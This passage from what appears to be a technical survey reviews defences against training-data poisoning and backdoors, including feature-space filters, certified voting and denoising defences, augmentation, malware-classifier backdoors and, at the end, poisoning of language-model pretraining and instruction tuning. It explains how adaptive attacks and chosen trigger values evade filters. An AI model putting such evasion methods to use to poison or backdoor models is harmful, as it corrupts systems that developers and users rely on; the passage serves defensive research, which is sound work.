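Their filter compares images at several depths of the network instead of only at the end. At each batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the network's intermediate outputs, it records the average and variance of each channel, and these form the image's characteristic vector. The filter also computes a vector for each class and removes an image if its vector is closer to another class's vector than to that of its labelled class.

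The table shows how often attacks still succeeded after filtering, averaged over four architectures. De Gaspari and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence, so every rate would be 100% without filtering.

| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | Characteristic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Bullseye polytope | 66% | 55% | 4% |
| Gradient matching | 48% | 66% | 4% |

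Deep k-NN's failures here are consistent with the results of Peri and colleagues. At 14% of 500 images, the 70 poisoned ships would outnumber the 50 clean ones, and k would have to exceed 140 to guarantee that the poisoned ships couldn't form a majority among the k neighbours. De Gaspari and colleagues report that Deep k-NN generally worked at lower poisoning fractions and failed as the fraction grew.

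Filtering with characteristic vectors left the model's accuracy almost unchanged at 89.6%, which suggests that it removed few useful images. De Gaspari and colleagues report attack success rates and accuracy, but not the share of poisoned images removed. They found that most of the poisoned images their filter missed had no effect on the model. The method needs a pretrained network to supply the features, so they left training from scratch for later work.

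EPIC stopped every attack in this setting, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 74% at best, and to between 16% and 33% when EPIC chose 30% of the data as medoids. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference from EPIC's original results to the size of the training set. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, which leaves far more clean images after filtering than a set of 500 images does.

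### SAGE

Han and colleagues start from a few images that an expert has already checked. Their standard set has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. SAGE gives every other training image i the score

*(sum of exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) over the poisoned j) / (sum of exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) over all j),*

where j runs over the checked images, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.7 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to the two poisoned ones is 0.8, it scores about 0.27 and stays. If that similarity is 0.9, it scores about 0.57 and SAGE removes it.

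The features come from a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so the poison cannot influence them. Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images (1% of the data). Each table cell gives the average number of poisoned images removed, followed by the number of clean ones.

| Attack | Bound | Deep k-NN | EPIC | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8/255 | 34 / 187 | 388 / 8,804 | 490 / 506 |
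| Bullseye polytope | 8/255 | 65 / 187 | 448 / 8,794 | 500 / 347 |
| Bullseye polytope | 22/255 | 219 / 187 | 427 / 8,863 | 500 / 358 |
| Gradient matching | 8/255 | 19 / 186 | 58 / 19,347 | 482 / 362 |
| Gradient matching | 22/255 | 56 / 186 | 57 / 19,945 | 496 / 331 |

Deep k-NN found only 7% of the feature-collision images, compared with nearly all in the tests by Peri and colleagues. The attack was weaker here, succeeding in only 15% of trials with no defence, and the hard bound probably kept many images from reaching the target's class in feature space. Deep k-NN found more as the bound loosened. A tight pixel bound can therefore help an attacker evade even a filter that works in feature space, because it limits how far the features move.

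But bullseye polytope succeeded in every trial at 8/255, and Deep k-NN still detected only 13% of its images. So an attack can work without placing most of its images among another class, probably because 500 images can together shift the model's boundary even if each one moves only part of the way toward that class.

EPIC removed 58 of the gradient-matching poisoned images with perturbations of at most 8/255 while deleting about 39% of the dataset. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 194. EPIC still lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 10%, which fits the claim that only a few poisoned images matter to the attack.

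However, the success rates in these from-scratch tests are weaker evidence about detection than the counts of removed images. Deep k-NN also cut the success rate from 75% to 10%, but it removed only 19 poisoned images, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 205 of 50,000 images shouldn't lower accuracy by five points, so another difference in the retraining may have contributed to both drops. Each success rate also comes from only 20 trials.

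SAGE was less successful against clean-label backdoors that poisoned 10% of the target class. It cut the success rate of Narcissus, an attack that optimises its trigger on public data, from 91% to 13%. Against the three versions of *Wicked Oddities*, which adds a trigger to unusual images, SAGE left success rates of 27% to 46%. Activation clustering left them at 89% to 94%, almost the same as without a defence. SPECTRE did not change the success rate of the version with a visible patch. These filters therefore seem to flag few of the unusual images in *Wicked Oddities*, even though those images are far from others in their class.

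*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports similar problems with methods that examine a trained model to find a backdoor's target class. According to the paper, three detectors designed to work without knowing the type of attack all failed on clean-label backdoors. One of them could identify Narcissus's target class only after a change that made clean models look more suspicious than backdoored ones.

To use SAGE, the developer must first find two poisoned images. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images on average. An inspector who recognised only 14% of the poisoned images, the rate in the human study, would have to check more than 1,400. Han and colleagues expect slow forensic work to do better than ordinary inspection. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random without balancing the classes,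 SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

### Mislabelled points that pass

Conversely, a point with the wrong label can pass a feature-space filter, as Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE work best when the model learns to assign the attacker's label whenever it detects the trigger, regardless of what else is in the picture.

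Qi and colleagues prevent the model from relying on the trigger alone. They add the trigger to images from every class but give the attacker's label to only some of them, leaving the others correctly labelled. The model then has to use both the trigger and the rest of the picture to fit the labels, so the poisoned images' features stay closer to those of clean images.

This also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in training and the full trigger afterwards. In the "blend" version, the attacker divides a trigger picture into pieces and blends a random half of them into each poisoned image at 15% opacity. In the "patch" version, the attacker adds one of four semi-transparent patches to each poisoned image and later uses two opaque patches together.

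The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter removed from CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 images with the attacker's label, about 0.3% of the data. The two adaptive attacks also used 150 or 300 correctly labelled images with triggers.

| Attack | Label on the 150 images | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | wrong | 98% | 100% | 100% |
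| Label-consistent backdoor | correct | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Adaptive blend | wrong | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive patch | wrong | 10% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed at most 0.5% of the clean images in these tests, and spectral signatures removed about 4% to 5%. SPECTRE cut the label-consistent backdoor's success rate from 94% to 2% despite the correct labels, but the adaptive patch attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Removing most of the poisoned images doesn't always stop an attack. Spectral signatures removed 94% of the label-consistent images on average, and that attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

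The adaptive attacks also have limits. Without the correctly labelled images, the blend attack's success rate rose from 77% to 89%, but SPECTRE removed 67% of the mislabelled images instead of 7%. With 1,000 mislabelled images, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still find some difference between them and the clean images in feature space. A person who saw the 150 images could also notice the wrong labels.

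### Which attackers knew about the filter

Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to defeat a known family of filters. The tests of Deep k-NN, EPIC, characteristic vectors and SAGE used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to those filters.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about the defence, but for gradient matching they used poisoned datasets that the attack's creators had published. They suggest that an attacker could evade EPIC by making the effective poisoned images cluster together, as in the example with gradients at 5 and 5.1. They expect this to take too much computation, but think a careful choice of base images is worth studying. De Gaspari and colleagues give the attacker the training data, the training procedure and the feature network, but they do not use attacks designed to avoid the filter.

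*Bullseye Polytope* explicitly assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the filters, and notes that a stronger attack could take the neighbour test into account. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an attacker could evade SAGE by making the poisoned images less alike, which would make each one less effective. Hiding the checked images from the attacker wouldn't prevent this evasion, because SAGE depends on the unchecked poison resembling the checked poison.

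According to *TraceGuard* (2026), the central difficulty of detection is that once a defence relies on some feature of the poison, an attacker can add a constraint that suppresses the feature while keeping the effect on training. The developer, meanwhile, may not know what to look for. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, every defence tested failed in some cases when several attacks poisoned the same dataset. Spectral signatures, the best of the existing defences on CIFAR-10, failed on traffic signs.

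### Apparent labels and filter results

Poisoned data can pass or fail the filters whether its labels look correct or wrong, and there are examples of all four cases. The feature-collision example is doubtful because its images contained a faint copy of the target and had no hard bound on how much they could be changed. De Gaspari and colleagues say that a distance penalty doesn't guarantee that such images still match their labels.

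| | The filter removes most points | Most points pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Looks correctly labelled | Feature collision: Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 (doubtful) | Gradient matching at 8/255: Deep k-NN removed 19 of 500 |
| Looks mislabelled | *BadNets*: SPECTRE removed 100% | Adaptive patch: SPECTRE removed 0% |

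## Defences that rely on the attacker's limits

The filters in the last section look for traces of the poison, so an attacker can evade them by suppressing those traces. A certified defence doesn't depend on traces and instead assumes a limit on what the attacker can do, such as a maximum number of poisoned points. It comes with a certificate, a proof that no attack within the limit can do more than a stated amount of damage. The certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it no longer holds if the attacker exceeds the limit.

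### A ceiling on the damage

If a filter confines the attacker to a known feasible set, the developer can calculate a ceiling on the damage. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this for linear classifiers. The attacker may add any points from the feasible set F, up to a fraction p of the number of clean points. For any parameters θ, they define

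*U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + p × (highest loss of θ on any point in F).*

The trained model's average loss on the clean data can't exceed U(θ), for these reasons:

1. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so their total is no higher than the total for θ.
2. The poisoned points add most to the total for θ if they all sit where θ has its highest loss, so that total is at most U(θ).
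3. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total.

This holds for every θ, so the developer looks for the θ that gives the lowest upper bound. This is a min-max problem, in which the developer picks the model for which the attacker's maximum damage is smallest.

Suppose again that the model is an average, the clean values are 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker may add one value between 0 and 4. At θ = 2, the average squared error on the clean values is 0.67 and the highest loss on any value in F is 4, so the ceiling is 0.67 + 4/3 = 2. The attacker does the most damage by adding 0 or 4, but this raises the clean error only to 0.92, so the ceiling is correct but loose. If a filter narrows F to values from 1 to 3, the ceiling falls to 1.

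To find a good θ, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly pick the worst allowed point for the current model and adjust the model to fit that point better. The points they pick also form an attack, so the same calculation gives both an upper bound on the damage and an example of damage an attacker can actually do.

They first assumed that the developer knows the true class centroids and uses them to set a centroid filter and a slab filter.

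| Dataset | Poison added | Clean error | Highest error found | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | far above the attack |

Most of IMDB's 89,527 word features are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. They let the attacker vary poisoned points a great deal and still pass the filter, but they do not increase the distance between the two classes.

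A real developer must estimate the centroids from data that may contain poison. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets. With 30%, their attack raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. If the classes are equal in size and all the poison carries one label, 30% poison equals 60% of that class's clean points and pulls its centroid 37.5% of the way towards the poison. This rotates the line that the slab filter uses, so points far outside the original feasible set pass.

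The calculation needs clean data, so it helps a developer choose a filter at the design stage but can't certify a model trained on suspect data. It also assumes that test data resembles training data and that the filter discards no important clean points. The ceiling does not hold for neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the loss filter could fit into the framework. The ceiling applies to average error, so an attack on a single test image could succeed even if average error stays well below it.

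### Why some datasets resist poisoning

MNIST-1-7 is hard to poison even without a filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best known attacks on undefended linear classifiers, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. They note that some earlier evaluations on MNIST-1-7 used only a small part of the training data.

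To explain the differences between datasets, they measure three quantities along the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and size is the width of the feasible set. The table gives the results for SVMs. Adult is a dataset of census records, and filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary between the classes.

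| Dataset | Clean error | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low clean error is no protection. Filtered Enron starts at 0.2% and collapses, while Adult starts at 21.5% and hardly moves.

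The theory behind the table is the ceiling of Steinhardt and colleagues with the clean model as θ. For an SVM, ignoring regularisation, it becomes

*error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + p × (1 + size).*

Well-separated classes with little spread keep the first term low, and a narrow feasible set keeps the second low. Suya and colleagues mostly showed a correlation, but the vulnerability of MNIST-1-7 also changed gradually when they varied one factor and held the other fixed.

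Filters help less on datasets whose classes overlap, because they can shrink the feasible set but can't separate the classes. On Enron, the centroid and slab filters raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

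A limit on the number of poisoned points supports a guarantee for individual predictions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every test input. A fixed formula assigns each point to a part based only on the point's contents, so adding or removing a point changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

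Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "stop sign", 14 for "speed limit" and 6 for other signs. Each model that the attacker switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit" narrows the gap of 16 by two. After eight switches the vote is tied at 22 each, and a ninth changes the result. The prediction therefore survives any eight additions or removals if ties go to "stop sign", and any seven if they go to "speed limit". In general, it survives

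*⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋*

changes, where the runner-up gets an extra vote if it would win a tie. Altering an existing point counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, and can affect two models. So eight changes cover only four altered images.

The poisoned points can be arbitrary, with any label and a perturbation of any size. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

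The defence lowers accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The certificate in the table is the number of changes that at least half the test images withstand.

| Dataset | Models | Certificate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
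| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes of graphics-card time in total, and a developer can train them in parallel. But an ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gradient-matching attacks also altered 500 images, which count as 1,000 changes, more than a hundred times the number the certificate covers.

A larger attack may still fail, because the proof pessimistically assumes that one poisoned point is enough to change a model's vote. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) tested a later voting method with 250 models against gradient matching. The attack succeeded 10% of the time, although the method's accuracy was only 70.2%.

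The certificate is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images, and each needs only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels and kept 89.0% accuracy. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker alters even one image, because every model depends on the shared features.

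*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each point in several models, according to a fixed pattern. Defences against attackers who can add arbitrary points may not have much more room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that any defence can tolerate at most roughly N/n poisoned points, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get the test input right. If that learner needs 1,000 examples, a dataset of 50,000 tolerates on the order of 50 poisoned points. If the conjecture is true, voting over separate parts of the dataset is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, but it needs a learner that does well with little data, which is easier to find for digits than for photographs.

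Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, strengthen the guarantee against label flips by calculating how many flips each model needs before it switches, rather than assuming that one is enough. In the vote above, if every model needs at least three, the attacker needs at least 27 flips to switch nine models, so the prediction survives 26 flips instead of eight. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips at the median than 1,000 models certified under the one-flip assumption. The exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width, and the paper uses looser bounds for networks of ordinary width.

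### Adding noise and removing it

Another kind of defence relies on the limited size of the attacker's changes. A faint perturbation works only because the attacker chose its direction carefully, so a larger amount of random noise can mask it. Hong and colleagues add noise to every training image, then clean the images with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. The developer trains on the cleaned images without having to identify the poisoned ones.

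To obtain a certificate, the developer repeats the whole process many times with fresh noise, trains a model each time and lets the models vote. This is a form of randomised smoothing, a technique from evasion research. If a share a of the models agrees on a prediction, and a is more than half, the prediction is safe from perturbations up to a radius of

*σ × Φ⁻¹(a),*

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. For a = 99%, Φ⁻¹(a) is about 2.33, so noise of σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58. (In practice a is a cautious estimate from a sample of models.)

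The certificate has a narrow scope:

- The attacker perturbs training images but leaves their labels alone.
- The radius limits the L2 norms of all the perturbations in the training set added together, not the norm of each one.
- The test input is unaltered, so backdoor triggers aren't covered.
- The guarantee applies to the vote, not to any single model, and holds with a chosen high probability.

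At 8/255, the perturbation of a single CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm of 1.74, which already exceeds the radius in the example, and the norms of 500 such perturbations add up to about 870. Hong and colleagues therefore tested attacks far larger than those they can certify against.

In the reported experiments, the defence nevertheless cut the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%. The table shows three of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16/255. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor designed for networks trained from scratch. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the model's accuracy on clean images.

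| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope, pretrained network | 100% / 93.5% | 0% / 93.3% | 0% / 92.7% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 65% / 92.3% | 9% / 86.5% | 3% / 71.9% |
| Sleeper Agent, from scratch | 35% / 92.4% | 17% / 86.1% | 8% / 73.0% |

The headline range leaves out some results where the defence did worse. When the attacks used an L2 bound instead, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time at σ = 0.1, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope still succeeded every time at that noise level. Two of the seven attacks, the label-consistent and hidden-trigger backdoors, succeeded at most 7% of the time even with no defence, so they are a weak test of the defence.

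More noise usually stops the attacks but blurs the images. Starting from a network pretrained on a large public collection recovers some of the lost accuracy. At σ = 0.25, pretraining raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0%, and gradient matching never succeeded. For everyday protection, the developer can denoise the data once and train a single model. The certificate takes far more computation, with 10,000 small models taking 1.7 days on one graphics card.

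An attacker who can exceed the perturbation bound could use changes too large for the noise to hide, such as a solid sticker. Denoising also doesn't change labels, so it can't correct an ordinary photograph with the wrong label. None of the attacks was designed to survive denoising. Hong and colleagues conclude from the gap between theory and practice that either current attacks are much weaker than they could be or the certificate is too cautious.

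### Limiting number and size together

Most clean-label attacks alter a limited number of images by a limited amount each, but voting defences do not use the second limit, and the denoising certificate combines both into one total. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) keeps them separate, with one limit on the number of altered points and others on the change to each input, each label and the test input. The framework therefore also covers backdoors, but not attackers who add or delete points.

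The developer trains many models on random samples of the data, with noise added to the inputs, the labels or both, and averages their predictions. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 50,000 points and each model trains on 500 points drawn at random. About 90% of the models then train on no altered points, and the noise masks small changes in the rest. The certificate comes from a bound on how far the attack can shift the probabilities of the randomised datasets. Rose and Oprea report the first certificates of this sort for attackers with general norm bounds. These certificates give a region of tolerable attacks instead of a single number, so a developer can see, for example, how many more altered points a model tolerates if each change is smaller.

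Other recent certificates follow the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who make bounded changes and attackers who insert arbitrary points, and could be combined with voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested an existing method of this type, which bounds the parameters that poisoned training could reach. They found that the bounds become too loose to be useful within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method avoids this looseness and certifies ordinary training without voting or noise, but they tested it only on small models.

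### Data augmentation

Developers already alter training images at random to make models more accurate, and stronger versions of this practice can disrupt poison without detecting it. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested four methods:

- Mixup averages two images and their labels. A blend of 60% frog and 40% ship gets the label "60% frog, 40% ship".
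- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
- Cutout blanks out a rectangle.
- MaxUp creates several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

Their explanation is that a targeted attack bends the model's decision boundary around one image, leaving a small pocket of the wrong class. Mixup penalises such pockets because it requires predictions to change smoothly between training images.

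The experiments used gradient matching to attack CIFAR-10 networks, with 1% poison and a perturbation bound of 16/255. In the adaptive version, the attacker optimises the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the defender's. The comparison also included DP-SGD, a training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise.

| Defence | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
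|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The title's claim of no trade-off holds only for the milder methods, which still let nearly half or more of the basic attacks succeed. The two strongest methods reduce accuracy by about five or six points. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so CutMix's apparent advantage against the adaptive attack is a difference of three trials.

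When the attacker exceeds the perturbation bound, the choice of method matters more. Borgnia and colleagues put a visible 4-by-4 patch on every image in the target class, and mixup left the backdoor's success rate at 100%. CutMix, which often covers the patch or separates it from the object, cut the rate to 36%. It also raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network had to learn what the class looks like instead of relying on the patch. With only a tenth of the class patched, CutMix lowered the success rate from 57% to 23%.

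Augmentation requires little computation and no estimate of the amount of poison. But it provides no certificate, and attacks designed to account for two-image mixup reversed more than half of the defence's gain.

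## Malware, text and web data

Perturbation bounds for images rest on the assumption that a small change leaves an input usable. That assumption fails for other kinds of data, because an email can't contain half a word and a slightly altered program may crash. Attackers in these settings must follow other rules, either instead of a limit on the size of the change or in addition to one.

### Whole-number counts

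Suppose a spam classifier counts only the words "meeting" and "invoice", and the average legitimate email contains the first word twice and the second three times. A centroid filter removes any email whose counts are more than 1 from that average. An attacker who searches over fractional counts might find (2.6, 3.7), which is √(0.36 + 0.49), or about 0.92, from the average and so passes the filter. But a real email must have whole-number counts, and rounding gives (3, 4), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the average, so the filter removes the email.

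Only five pairs of whole numbers pass this filter: the average and its four nearest neighbours, such as (3, 3). The attacker can add one word but not two. Random rounding, which Koh and colleagues used on real emails, doesn't solve the problem in such a small example. If the attacker starts from (2.5, 3.5), the squared distance after rounding averages 1, which meets the limit, but a quarter of the emails become (3, 4) and fail. When thousands of counts are fractional, the deviations largely cancel out and a small safety margin is enough.

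### Programs that must still run

Security companies train malware classifiers on files from threat-intelligence platforms. In NIST's example, antivirus engines label these files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a trigger. The engines correctly label these programs benign, so a classifier trained on them learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker later puts the trigger into malware. This is a clean-label attack, although software assigns the labels instead of a person.

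The classifier represents each Windows program as 2,351 numbers, including its size and the number of sections it contains. A norm means little here, because a change of 1,000 is trivial for a program's size in bytes but enormous for its number of sections. Severi and colleagues instead count the features that the trigger uses and check which of them an attacker can set without breaking the program. Most of the features come from hashing, which scrambles a program's contents into a fixed set of counts that an attacker can't easily steer. Only 35 features remain, and some of those depend on one another. Dropping the ones that would conflict leaves 17.

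To check that altered programs still worked, they tried to add triggers to 100 harmless programs and 100 pieces of malware for each of two classifiers, then ran the results in an isolated environment. Some attempts to add a trigger failed, nearly always because the program was already larger than the size the trigger required. Every harmless program that received the trigger kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked as malware.

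The restriction to 17 features also weakened the attack. When the attacker could choose any features, adding an eight-feature trigger to 6,000 harmless programs (1% of the training set) reduced one classifier's detection of triggered malware to less than 3%. The same strategy limited to the 17 editable features left detection at 56% in the tests of defences. Severi and colleagues report that poisoning 2% of the data roughly made up for the restriction.

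For Android apps, the attacker could add features but not remove any, because removing one might break the app. The additions were also limited to the lists of hardware and permissions that an app requests. With 2% of the data poisoned, the classifier detected 43% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught.

### Rare and common trigger values

The attacker also has to choose a value for each feature in the trigger. Rare values make a trigger easy to learn, because few clean programs contradict it, but they make the poisoned programs look unusual. A combination that occurs in many harmless programs is less conspicuous but harder for the model to learn.

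Severi and colleagues used the 32 most important features to test both kinds of trigger against three filters: spectral signatures, a clustering method called HDBSCAN, and Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. The last column of the table gives the calculated number of poisoned programs that would be removed by randomly deleting as many benign-labelled programs as the filter did.

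| Trigger values | Filter | Poisoned programs removed, of 6,000 | Clean programs removed | Poisoned programs removed by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | about 340 |
| Rare | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | about 900 |
| Rare | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | about 2,080 |
| Common combination | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | about 180 |
| Common combination | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | about 890 |
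| Common combination | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | about 2,290 |

Against the common combination, Isolation Forest did little better than chance and the other two filters did worse. Isolation Forest's perfect result on rare values also depended on reducing the data to important features; on the full set, it found only about 1% of the poison. But the common combination made a weaker backdoor. Without a filter, the classifier still caught 83% of malware with that trigger, compared with 59% for the rare one.

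*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that attackers can give up less than this for stealth. The researchers kept the trigger features fixed, compared eight rules for choosing their values, and poisoned 1% of the training data in two versions of a public malware dataset. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate without filtering, followed by the share of the poison that Isolation Forest found. The filter flagged 2% of the points, so deleting the same number at random would remove about 2% of the poison.

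| Trigger values | 2018 data | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest observed | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 94% / 6% | 93% / 29% |
| Low-influence values that occur together | 79% / 1% | 99% / 10% |
| Combination common in harmless programs | 87% / 0% | 72% / 3% |
| Taken from typical harmless programs | 43% / 0% | 67% / 0% |

The other filters showed the same pattern. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poison for the most conspicuous rules, but 1% to 10% for the rules in the second and third rows. Clustering found 64% to 77% for the former and 27% to 44% for the latter. Spectral signatures did far better on rare values here than in the earlier study. Utomo and colleagues put the features on a common scale before filtering, which may explain the difference because the method depends on the direction of greatest variance, but the studies differ in other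 ways too.

The success rates in the table apply when the attacker poisons harmless programs that resemble malware. When the researchers chose harmless programs at random, no rule succeeded more than 18% of the time on the 2024 data. They also changed numbers in the datasets without building the corresponding programs, so some of the triggers may be hard to produce in real programs. The study doesn't report how many clean programs each filter removed, which a security company would need to know before using a filter.

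### Using the attacker's limits against the attack

A defence can also exploit these restrictions. Severi, Boboila and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, assume that all the poison has the benign label, because the attacker can't change labels, and that an effective trigger uses the most important features. Their defence has four steps:

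1. Keep only the few features that matter most to a simple classifier.
2. Group the benign-labelled points into clusters by density.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious points, add the clusters on which it has the lowest loss, and repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
4. Delete the remaining clusters, or overwrite their most important features with values from the accepted ones.

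The defence was tested on network traffic from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers, after about 1,100 features had been reduced to four. Filters designed for images had failed on the same data. Activation clustering never found the poison. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures removed 1,000 points, about 54 of them poisoned, compared with about 50 expected from random deletion.

At a 1% poisoning rate, with a classifier built from decision trees, deleting the suspect clusters cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 0.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. Overwriting features instead kept more data but only cut the success rate to about 10%.

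The defence worked much less well for a neural network. Between 11% and 32% of the poison remained in its training data, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was between 46% and 65%. The defence also missed 31% to 65% of the poison in the tree-based classifier's data when the attack used a stealthier trigger that imitates normal relationships in the traffic, although that trigger was less effective to begin with. An attacker who knew about the defence could avoid the most important features, but the researchers expect this to weaken the attack.

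### What counts as a label in text

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

*−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],*

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Every token is therefore a label for the text before it and part of the input for the text after it.

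Whoever writes the document chooses all of these labels. If a web page contains the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon", the sentence is false, but "Lyon" is the correct next token because it is the next word on the page. Nobody can change the labels without changing the text, so "clean-label" has no clear meaning for pretraining text, although a reviewer can still ask whether a document is true, harmless or ordinary.

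Instruction tuning, a later stage of training, uses something closer to a label because the model trains on requests paired with good responses. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the response as the label and calls an attack clean-label if the injected text is meaningful and grammatical. This standard is loose because a request to recommend a phone has many acceptable answers, including ones that name the attacker's product, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has one correct class out of ten. The attacker can therefore influence the model considerably without writing a response that a reviewer would call wrong.

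### Instruction data with correct answers

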